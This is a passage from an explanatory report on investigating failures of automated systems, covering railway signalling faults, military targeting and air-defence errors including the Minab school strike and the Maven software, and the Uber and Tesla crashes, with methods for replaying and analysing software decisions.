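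Restarting the system to restore the limits also erased evidence of why the upload had failed, because it cleared the volatile memory, including the state of the program after the failure. RAIB could establish where in the process the limits had gone missing and why nobody in the control centre knew, but it could not be certain which software fault had stopped the upload.

Without the contents of the memory, engineers can restart a copy of the system repeatedly and wait for the fault to recur. If an upload fails once in 1,000 restarts, they need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If the copy does fail, it might have done so for a different reason than the original system.

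RAIB's own investigation became public only in February 2018, four months after the incident, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *RAIB to investigate Cambrian line ERTMS failure* (2018). The IET's *Rail safety body investigates unexplained loss of signalling data* reported that the cause was still unknown at that time. RAIB published its final report on 19 December 2019, 26 months after the incident.

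### Yokohama: a driverless train that ran backwards

At about 8:15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It hit the buffer at about 25 kilometres per hour, two and a half times the speed the buffer was designed for. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021).

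The next day, the operating company said that data transmission had been normal and that the train had confirmed its change of direction (The Japan Times, 2019). Both statements were correct, but the confirmation didn't show which way the motors would turn.

Two wires carried the direction to the motor controllers. The F wire had power for outbound trips and the R wire for inbound ones. If neither had power, the controllers kept the last direction stored in their memory. The train's confirmation was based on a separate pair of wires, which selected the end that counted as the front. An early design would have used the F and R wires for the confirmation too. The companies changed it because a train that slightly overshot a platform had to move back, and its F and R wires would then have contradicted the direction of the trip.

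The train's recorder showed that the F wire had lost power an hour before the accident, during an earlier outbound trip. The stored direction hid the fault until the train next had to change from inbound to outbound.

| Departure | Direction ordered | Wire with power | Direction stored | Direction travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:15 p.m. | Outbound | F, until it broke on the way | Outbound | Outbound |
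| 7:43 p.m. | Inbound | R | Inbound | Inbound |
| 8:15 p.m. | Outbound | Neither | Inbound | Inbound |

Investigators found the broken wire in an equipment compartment in the first car. One end had melted onto the edge of a stainless steel rail in the car's body. The wire had been resting against the rail's sharp, laser-cut edge without enough protection, and its insulation was only 0.4 millimetres thick. The board concluded that vibration had gradually worn through the insulation. The resulting short circuit lasted about a quarter of a second, which was too brief to trip the 15-amp circuit breaker. A separate 5-amp breaker for the direction wires would probably have tripped and stopped the train.

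The train could detect backward running, but only when the F or R wire had power to indicate which direction was backward. Another safeguard was meant to brake a train that ran past the end of the platform, but it relied on an antenna in the first car. That car was now at the rear, so the antenna reached the protected section only after the other end of the train had hit the buffer. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was going the wrong way.

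The board tested the explanation. When investigators pressed a damaged wire of the same type against similar steel, it sparked, broke and left similar marks. In a vibration test, insulation lost more than a tenth of its thickness in 14 days. At that rate it would have worn through in under five months, but the train had been in use for about six years. The contact in service must therefore have been lighter or less constant than in the test. The test showed that vibration could damage the wire, but not how long the damage would take in service.

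For the last test, investigators ran another train inbound on a depot track, disconnected its F wire and ordered it to go outbound, but it set off inbound. One run was enough because they knew which part to disable and what should happen if they were right.

The board also asked why nobody had foreseen the problem. The operator, the train's manufacturer and the equipment suppliers had held 63 design meetings in various combinations. The manufacturer thought the stored direction was used only for braking. The supplier of the motor controllers assumed that a command to move would arrive only after another circuit had checked the direction. Each assumption was reasonable for an ordinary train, but nobody examined what would happen on this one if a direction wire broke. Six other Japanese operators of driverless lines used systems that compared several sources of information about direction and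 kept the train still if the sources disagreed.

The board passed its findings about the broken wire and the motor controllers to the transport ministry on 14 June 2019, 13 days after the accident. It published the full explanation on 18 February 2021.

### Repeated faults and single events

The Circle Line team could find a faulty train without understanding its electronics because they had 259 incidents to compare. An investigator with only one incident can't separate a pattern from a coincidence this way. But a single accident may follow many smaller failures that nobody noticed. Before the Washington collision, the track circuit had failed under almost every train for five days, and investigators used the logs to trace the start of the trouble to one morning's repair work. So it is worth searching old logs for the same fault before treating an accident as unique.

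| Case | Event | Main facts established | Cause published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 22 June 2009 | By 22 September 2009 | 27 July 2010 |
| Circle Line | August to November 2016 | 6 November 2016 | 11 November 2016 |
| Cambrian line | 19–20 October 2017 | By early 2018 | 19 December 2019, with the software fault not fully determined |
| Yokohama | 1 June 2019 | By 14 June 2019 | 18 February 2021 |

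When a failure really has happened only once, investigators usually need a physical test. A successful test shows that one mechanism can produce the failure, but others may be able to produce it too. In Yokohama, investigators could have made a train run backwards in other ways, such as by wiring the motors incorrectly, but they could rule these out because the recorder and the melted wire showed what had happened on the night of the accident. In Washington, the raised relay under the wrecked trains provided the same kind of evidence. On the Cambrian line, the equivalent evidence was lost when the restart cleared the memory that held it.

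Frequent failures also let investigators tell sooner whether a repair has worked. The Circle Line had averaged more than two incidents a day since August, so a few quiet weeks with PV46 out of service were good evidence that the problem had gone. If a fault might appear only once in several years, even a year without a failure is weak evidence that a repair has worked. Engineers then need to know the mechanism so that they can trigger the fault deliberately and check that the repaired system handles it correctly.

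## Military investigations: air defence, targeting and uncrewed aircraft

Armed forces often have excellent records of their own failures, because warships, missile batteries and command centres log radar tracks, messages and orders. Outsiders seldom see these records, because the force that made the mistake usually owns them, chooses who examines them and decides how much to publish.

### Two inquiries into one crash

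After a serious crash, the U.S. Air Force commonly runs two investigations. A safety board works first, usually for about a month, to prevent another accident. An accident board then writes a report for families, courts and the press. An accident board wrote the report on the OA-1K that crashed in October 2025.

| | Safety board | Accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Can speak under a promise of confidentiality | Get no such promise |
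| Recorder data and wreckage | Passes the facts to the accident board | Publishes them unless they are classified |
| Opinion on the cause | Stays inside the armed forces | Appears in the public report |
| Use in court | Confidential statements stay out | Evidence can go in, but not the opinion on the cause |

As in civil investigations, the promise of confidentiality encourages witnesses to admit mistakes. It can also cover the aircraft manufacturer's engineers. American courts have largely upheld it. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), an appeals court protected what witnesses told Air Force safety investigators in confidence, but not the factual findings of mechanics who examined the wreck. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that freedom of information law did not oblige the Air Force to release such statements.

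Under this arrangement, the accident board has to interview people again weeks later, when they may be more guarded. Its public report can therefore rest on thinner evidence than the private one, and nobody outside can check whether the two agree. The effect of promising confidentiality is also hard to measure, since nobody knows what a witness would have said without the promise. The argument for confidentiality seems good for statements but weak for measurements, because an altitude reading stays the same whether or not people expect to see it in court.

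### Secrets, lost wreckage and commanders

Military secrecy can hide ordinary negligence. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When relatives obtained a declassified copy around 2000, it described an engine fire and neglected maintenance, and contained very little about the secret equipment. Courts refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even dull details of the aircraft could have been sensitive at the time. They may have been, but a judge could have read the report in private in 1953 to decide.

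The enemy may also have the wreck. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 surveillance drone and said its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. U.S. officials blamed a malfunction. Neither side published enough data for outsiders to tell which was right.

Troops sometimes destroy a wreck to keep it from the enemy. On 9 April 2010 an Air Force CV-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed while landing at night in Afghanistan, killing four people. American forces bombed the remains, and investigators never recovered the flight recorder. The president of the accident board, Brigadier General Donald Harvel, concluded that a loss of engine power had probably contributed to the crash. The general who convened the board disagreed in writing, and the Air Force published both opinions that December. Publishing the dissent was the right choice because readers could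 see that the evidence was disputed and by whom.

U.S. law requires most voting members of a military aircraft accident board to come from outside the unit that lost the aircraft. The rule doesn't cover attacks on the wrong target, and in those cases a command may end up investigating its own officers.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had told the captain that a hostile fighter was diving towards them.

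The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and stores the tracks on magnetic tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the tapes with what the crew had reported.

| | What crew members reported | What the tapes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending, at about 7,800 feet | Climbing through about 12,000 feet |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
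| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | A civil code |

Aegis had measured the airliner's height correctly, so Fogarty had to explain how trained people misreported it. He traced the belief that it was an F-14 to an early identification error. An operator had selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas to read its signal, but the area his equipment monitored did not move with the aircraft as it flew away. He probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at the airport instead.

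Someone then called the contact an F-14 over the internal circuit, and others heard it. The crew were in a gun battle, and intelligence had told them that F-14s were at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that stress and fixation on the task had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". Several people reported a descent, but they had all heard the same warning, so their agreement was weak evidence.

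The displays made the mistake easier to make because the large screens showed an aircraft's position and heading but not whether it was climbing. To tell, an operator had to read the height from a small display, remember it and compare it with the next reading. Fogarty's inquiry recommended improving how the system presented height.

Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway proposed another source of error in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995). The ship had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131, which a nearby frigate was using. The old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up 4474 during the last minute would have seen accurate data showing a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. This would explain the reports without anyone having misread a number on the screen. It does not entirely replace Fogarty's explanation, because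 somebody still had to accept a sudden change without checking it. Investigators could tell from the tapes what the system had processed, but not which figures the crew had read.

At a press conference on the day of the attack, the top U.S. officer, Admiral William Crowe, repeated the crew's account of a fast, descending aircraft. Fogarty finished his report on 28 July, and the Pentagon released an edited version on 19 August, only 47 days after the attack. It openly contradicted Crowe's account, and the tapes made it hard to get the airliner's path wrong. But Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, so the command was investigating its own operation. The public version also left out that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired, which Crowe acknowledged on television in 1992.

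### Patriot and the RAF Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at them. In this case, the software classified the Tornado and the battery's crew decided to fire.

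The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, mainly because of its flight path. The Tornado was descending towards its base, which lay beyond the battery, so it looked much like a missile diving at the battery's radar. According to the summary of the British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published on 14 May 2004, the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

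The battery also sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code, but no reply came. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to act fast and trust the software. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The inquiry could establish several of these facts directly. The battery's equipment for the encrypted challenge was working but received no valid answer. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler type of challenge. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the friendly aircraft around them.

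The inquiry found it harder to determine why the transponder had not answered. A dead transponder, a wrong code or a switch in the wrong position could each explain a missing reply, and the missile had destroyed much of the aircraft. The inquiry judged that a power failure was the most likely reason and that the crew probably had no warning of it. It could support this by studying how the same equipment failed in other Tornados, which shows that such a failure was possible, but proving that it happened on this flight would have required a record of the transponder's power supply.

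In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its study of Patriot's performance. It covered three friendly fire incidents, including the loss of an American F/A-18 and its pilot ten days after the Tornado was lost. The system's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators learned to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in the first 30 days of the war, Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

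Those numbers make even a good classifier dangerous. Suppose software recognises all nine missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one mission in 1,000. It then produces 41 false alarms:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 18 per cent

An operator who always trusts this software will be wrong four times out of five. The board recommended more human oversight of major actions, better links between batteries and a lasting repair for the identification equipment, which had also performed poorly in exercises. The board was right to ask for better links as well as more oversight, because oversight can't help much if the operator has only a minute to decide and no information beyond the word "missile" on a screen.

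### Minab: what outsiders could establish

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children.

Independent investigators could not reach the school. Iran shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for talking, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. As after the loss of MH17, investigators had to rely on pictures instead of examining the site, but here much of the material came from the Iranian government's media, and Iran was at war with the suspected attacker.

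Satellite images, one of three kinds of evidence that outsiders used, showed that the school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) dates the wall separating the school from the base to between 2013 and 2016. Analysts can date a wall by finding the last image without it and the first image with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Anyone checking the site before the war could have seen that it had become a school.

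On 8 March an Iranian news agency released footage of a cruise missile hitting the base while smoke rose from the direction of the school. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says that Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The United States was the only country in the war using Tomahawks. The footage shows an attack on the base, not on the school, so it supports American responsibility for the school attack only because the two attacks were close together in place and time.

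Iranian state media also published photographs of missile parts lying on a table. Experts thought the parts were consistent with a Tomahawk, but they could have come from anywhere, including the strike on the base. Photographs of the parts in the rubble, before anyone moved them, would have been much stronger evidence. The case against the United States still looked strong by 10 March, because the video did not depend on the fragments and showed a missile unlike any known Iranian one.

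The sequence of events is less certain than who fired. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis, puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., but a teacher quoted by Airwars remembered the first missile at about 11:16. Shadows could help decide between these times. In Minab on that date, a vertical pole's shadow would have pointed about 28 degrees west of north at 10:45 and about 16 degrees at 11:16. If the video shows a usable shadow, investigators could use it to time the attack on the base, and the school must have been burning by then.

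The time between the missiles matters more. Just Security describes the principal moving children to a prayer room and phoning parents after the first missile, and asks whether anybody reassessed the target before the second. A Red Crescent doctor gave a similar account. But the teacher, who was in the schoolyard, said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, and an 11-year-old survivor said it came a few seconds after. The girl also remembered that, before any missile fell, the staff were planning to call parents. If the survivors' timing is right, nobody at a command centre could have seen the damage and intervened. The two survivors are probably more reliable than the doctor on the order of events, though stress makes people poor judges of time. Launch records should show the timing and whether two or three missiles hit the school, which witnesses also disagree about.

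### From a preliminary finding to an unpublished report

On 7 March President Trump said the strike "was done by Iran". Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had reportedly set the target coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of the base. One official told The Intercept that the strike was a "targeting error". Anonymous officials had therefore made the likely cause public 11 days after the strike.

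The official account has developed much more slowly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told senators on 14 May that an American bomb might have destroyed the school, the Miami Herald reported. Five days later he told a House committee that the strike there had "correlated" with an American one and described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. By saying "correlated", Cooper admitted that the two events coincided without admitting that one caused the other. Calling the site an active base was also misleading, because the active base was next door and the school had been walled off from it for about ten years.

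In late June Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Soon afterwards the Associated Press published a reconstruction based on video, satellite images and interviews. It reported that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the finding did not reach the people who developed targets. Outsiders could not have learned this from public material. It shows that the mistake came from a failure to pass on information rather than from poor imagery or analysis.

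Other reports that month suggested more people could have caught the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, said that officials had gone ahead despite warnings that old target information needed checking. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

Cooper told Congress that he had immediately ordered a fuller investigation under "an outside organization", according to News Times (2026). The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by the broadcaster KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. This is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few months. But Central Command was reviewing a report on a strike that its own officers had prepared, which weakens the benefit of bringing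 in an outsider.

In October, DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told colleagues the findings would stay private until after the elections of 3 November. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. If that is right, the findings were not being delayed to protect secrets or check facts.

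The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In September a spokesperson had said only that the incident remained under investigation. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a mistaken drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, as the Associated Press pointed out.

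Members of Congress demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in a letter dated 13 July (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already called for its publication and for a hearing covering any automated systems used to choose targets. UN human rights officials want an independent inquiry. The United States could publish the age of the data, the checks that officers skipped and the number of missiles without revealing its intelligence methods.

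### What part AI tools played at Minab

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials insist that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on each strike, so by that account it was a tool within a human process, not an autonomous system.

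In March investigators were examining whether AI had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely. By September, officials involved in the unpublished review were listing "overreliance" on AI as one factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline puts far more of the blame on AI than those officials did.

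The accounts from March and September can both be true. The wrong label was in the military's database, which Maven can't correct, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. People may have stopped checking the intelligence themselves because they believed the software did it for them.

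The staff cuts would have had a similar effect. An official told NPR that Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties, down from ten, according to Erfan. If that person had spent a 40-hour week on 1,000 targets, each would have got 2.4 minutes. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site.

To call Maven a contributing factor, investigators would need to show that the strike would probably not have happened without it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map, so old data can cause this kind of disaster without AI. In this case, though, a slower campaign would have given analysts more time to look at a current photograph. Just Security plausibly suggests that software may have made the old label seem more reliable than it was, but nobody has published evidence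 of what the officers saw on their screens.

The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or only displayed an entry that someone had added earlier. It also does not know how long anyone examined that entry, or whether Maven had access to the analyst's correction. The system's logs may contain much of this information. If the armed forces also kept the February version of the software and its data, investigators could rerun the same target and see whether any warning appeared.

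Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the company made dozens of changes, including functions that reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The changes show that such checks were feasible. Erfan also treats them as close to an admission, but later repairs are weak evidence of blame. American courts generally do not accept them as evidence of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make them.

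Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The new functions may be valuable, but outsiders cannot judge whether they address the right failure while the report on it remains private.

### The YFQ-42A: a conclusion without the data

The crash of the uncrewed YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 was simpler to investigate in most ways, because it happened at the manufacturer's own airport and no enemy had the wreckage. General Atomics declined to speculate about the cause that day, but a spokesman said that safeguards had "worked as intended". This was fair with regard to the lack of injuries, but it was too early to judge the safeguards as a whole.

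On 21 May, General Atomics blamed the mishap on the autopilot's figures for weight and centre of gravity. By then, it had carried out a joint review with the Air Force, and unnamed "technical authorities" had approved the revised software. Flights had resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

It is easy to see how this kind of error could destroy an aircraft just after takeoff. The lift from a wing grows with the square of the speed, so the lowest speed at which an aircraft can fly grows with the square root of its weight. If an autopilot's figure for the weight is 20 per cent too low, its calculated takeoff speed will be too low as well:

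√0.8 = 0.89, or about 11 per cent too slow

The farther back an aircraft's centre of gravity lies, the more readily its nose moves up or down, so a control movement that is right for one loading can be too strong for another. The YFQ-42A's autopilot uses non-linear inversion, which uses a model of the aircraft to work back from the required motion to the control movements that will produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, those control movements will be wrong.

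This explains how such a fault could cause a crash, but not what happened on 6 April. General Atomics has not said how large the error was or in which direction. The error could have come from a fuel sensor, a figure someone entered before the flight or the calculation itself. Each would need a different repair, and only an error in the calculation would be purely a software fault.

The company's president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the new autopilot had made about 43 flights, compared with almost 700,000 for the company's standard one. So few flights can easily miss a serious fault. One that appears on average once in 50 flights has a 42 per cent chance of never appearing in 43:

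(49 ÷ 50)⁴³ = 0.42

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, presented the crash as a risk worth taking, telling Defense One that it was better to accept risk in testing than in operations. That policy is sensible for an aircraft flying over a desert with nobody on board, but it works only if the test reveals the whole problem. Both parties to the review had reasons to finish quickly. General Atomics was competing with two other companies, while the Air Force expected to make a production decision by the end of September and was requesting nearly $1 billion for its first aircraft of this type.

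The Air Force's involvement makes the finding more credible than a company's word alone, since a customer doesn't want to buy an aircraft that crashes. But the public has only the joint review's conclusion, not its data. The finding would be much easier to check if the public also had the weight the autopilot used and the aircraft's actual takeoff weight.

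## Automated cars and AI agents: reconstructing a decision made by software

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian. In the last two and a half seconds before the impact, the car slowed from 45 to 39 miles per hour. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it had begun slowing for a right turn at the next junction. Anyone who knew only the car's movements could reasonably have concluded that it had detected her and started to brake.

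To explain a software decision, investigators need the inputs, such as sensor readings or a user's request, and the software's version, internal state and settings. In the Tempe crash, the internal state and settings explain most of what the car did.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

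The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing, and the system kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions. The system needed at least two positions to work out which way she was moving, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
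|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
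| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The system then held back its braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the human operator to react during the delay, but the NTSB found that the system alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, not when the delay began.

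The braking limits probably mattered more than the delay. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If it could not avoid a collision within those limits, it would only slow down gradually. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at once, as hard as both limits allowed, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour. Uber later raised the second limit from 5 to 20, which in the same calculation reduces the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour. Investigators could not have learned from a video of the crash how much that limit mattered.

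The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing. Investigators could explain the car's behaviour because Uber gave them data covering the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. They also had the operator's phone records and video of her. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

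The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published on 24 May 2018, outlined the sequence of events. The detailed timeline came out in early November 2019, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The board's report on the cause followed on 19 November, 20 months after the crash, according to a letter from the NTSB (2019) to the road safety regulator.

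### The 2026 Tesla crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, continued straight where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. He also said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, which adds that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes but leaves the driver responsible.

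The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD, but data recovered from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour where the limit was 30.

This question was much easier to answer than the one in Tempe. If the driver's foot on the pedal caused the acceleration, investigators don't need the internal state of a learned model to explain it. They still need to find out why he pressed the pedal. He could have done it deliberately, mistaken it for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on it, which would fit his own account. The Next Web's summary, that the NTSB blamed the driver and not FSD, therefore went too far. The board said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation.

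Tesla's head of AI had published data three days after the crash, giving a speed of 73 miles per hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His figures agree with the NTSB's, but both sets probably come from the same car's logs, so neither independently confirms the other. Pedal data is also less useful when the dispute is about what the car should have done, as in Benavides v. Tesla, where the driver had pressed the accelerator too.

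### Redacted crash reports

U.S. carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports, but companies can ask the agency to withhold confidential business information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, another vehicle hit a Tesla from behind after it had stopped in a live freeway lane, and the Tesla's driver died. The reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were stationary. Tesla had blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and the field about the system's operating area.

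Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same complaint that November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, questioning how much the public can learn from federal records in this form.

The missing descriptions matter because a system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. A car might stop in a freeway lane because the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or because the driver had fallen ill and stopped responding. Some redaction is reasonable, since a description could reveal private details about a victim or how the system works. Hiding the software version is harder to justify, since Tesla owners can read it on their screens. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether several crashes involved the same release. NHTSA can see the full reports, so the redactions mainly prevent the public from checking whether the regulator is doing its job.

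### How replay works

Investigators who have both the inputs and the software can test an explanation by replay, which means running recorded inputs through the same software again to see whether it behaves as it did before the accident. A careful replay goes like this:

1. Load the version of the software, learned model, map and settings that the machine was using, preferably on the same type of processor.
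2. Restore the program's internal state from a moment before the accident. If nobody saved it, start the recording early enough for the program to build it up again.
3. Feed in the recorded inputs in their original order and with their original timing.
4. Compare the results with the original log. If they differ, something is missing from the replay.
5. Change one thing, such as keeping an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and run the recording again.

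Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash, but it changed many things at once. It ran the crash data through the September 2018 version of its software and told the NTSB that this version would have recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the car's sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. It does not show which change would have prevented the crash, because the new version contained all the relevant repairs and others. The result also came from the company whose software was under investigation.

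A replay becomes less reliable as soon as the software acts differently than it did in the accident. If the car brakes earlier, its position no longer matches the recording, so the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen. From then on, a simulator has to generate the inputs.

Randomness can also make a decision hard to reproduce, especially with language models, which usually choose each piece of text partly at random. Investigators can try to repeat the choices if they know the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow, and the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Even then the output may differ, because a server processes many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change a close choice. In a car or robot, two messages arriving in a different order can also change the result.

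An AI agent also depends on services that may have changed. A web page may have new text, and investigators can't repeat a query to a deleted database, so they need recordings of the original replies. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, just as the military and its supplier changed their targeting software after the Minab strike. Some of the text the model processed may also be gone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that text manipulated by an attacker may exist only briefly and leave no trace after the incident.

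### Finding the critical seconds automatically

Going through long recordings by hand is slow. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) automates part of the work for Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's modules send each other messages about the objects around the car, their likely movements and the car's planned path. ACAV uses these messages to look for the cause of a crash.

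ACAV first divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards stretches with no junction, vehicle or other relevant feature nearby. In the team's tests, this removed 62 per cent of the frames but kept 94 per cent of the critical ones. ACAV then compares the car's plans with what other road users did later in the recording. It checks whether the car ignored another vehicle, predicted its path wrongly, made a bad decision such as overtaking at a junction, planned an unsafe speed, or failed to follow a sound plan.

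ACAV found at least one cause in 103 of 110 simulated crashes, and the seven it missed were minor scrapes. But it listed loss of control in all 103, because every crash took place in simulated rain or snow. Nobody can tell how much loss of control contributed without knowing how often the car also lost control on trips that ended safely.

The team also collected 1,206 crashes from versions of Apollo in which it had planted a fault. This was a better test because the researchers knew the cause of each crash. ACAV identified 96 per cent of the crashes due to prediction faults and 86 per cent of those due to planning faults. It treated a problem as the main cause if that problem lasted much longer than the others. This rule suits a planted fault that is always present, but a brief problem can matter more. In Tempe, some of the important changes in classification were only tenths of a second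 apart.

ACAV depends on what the driving software logs. When the team tried it on another driving program, Autoware, ACAV could not detect two of its five types of cause because Autoware did not record the necessary information. The team tested ACAV only in simulators, so its success rate on real crashes is unknown.

### Drones whose model changes in flight

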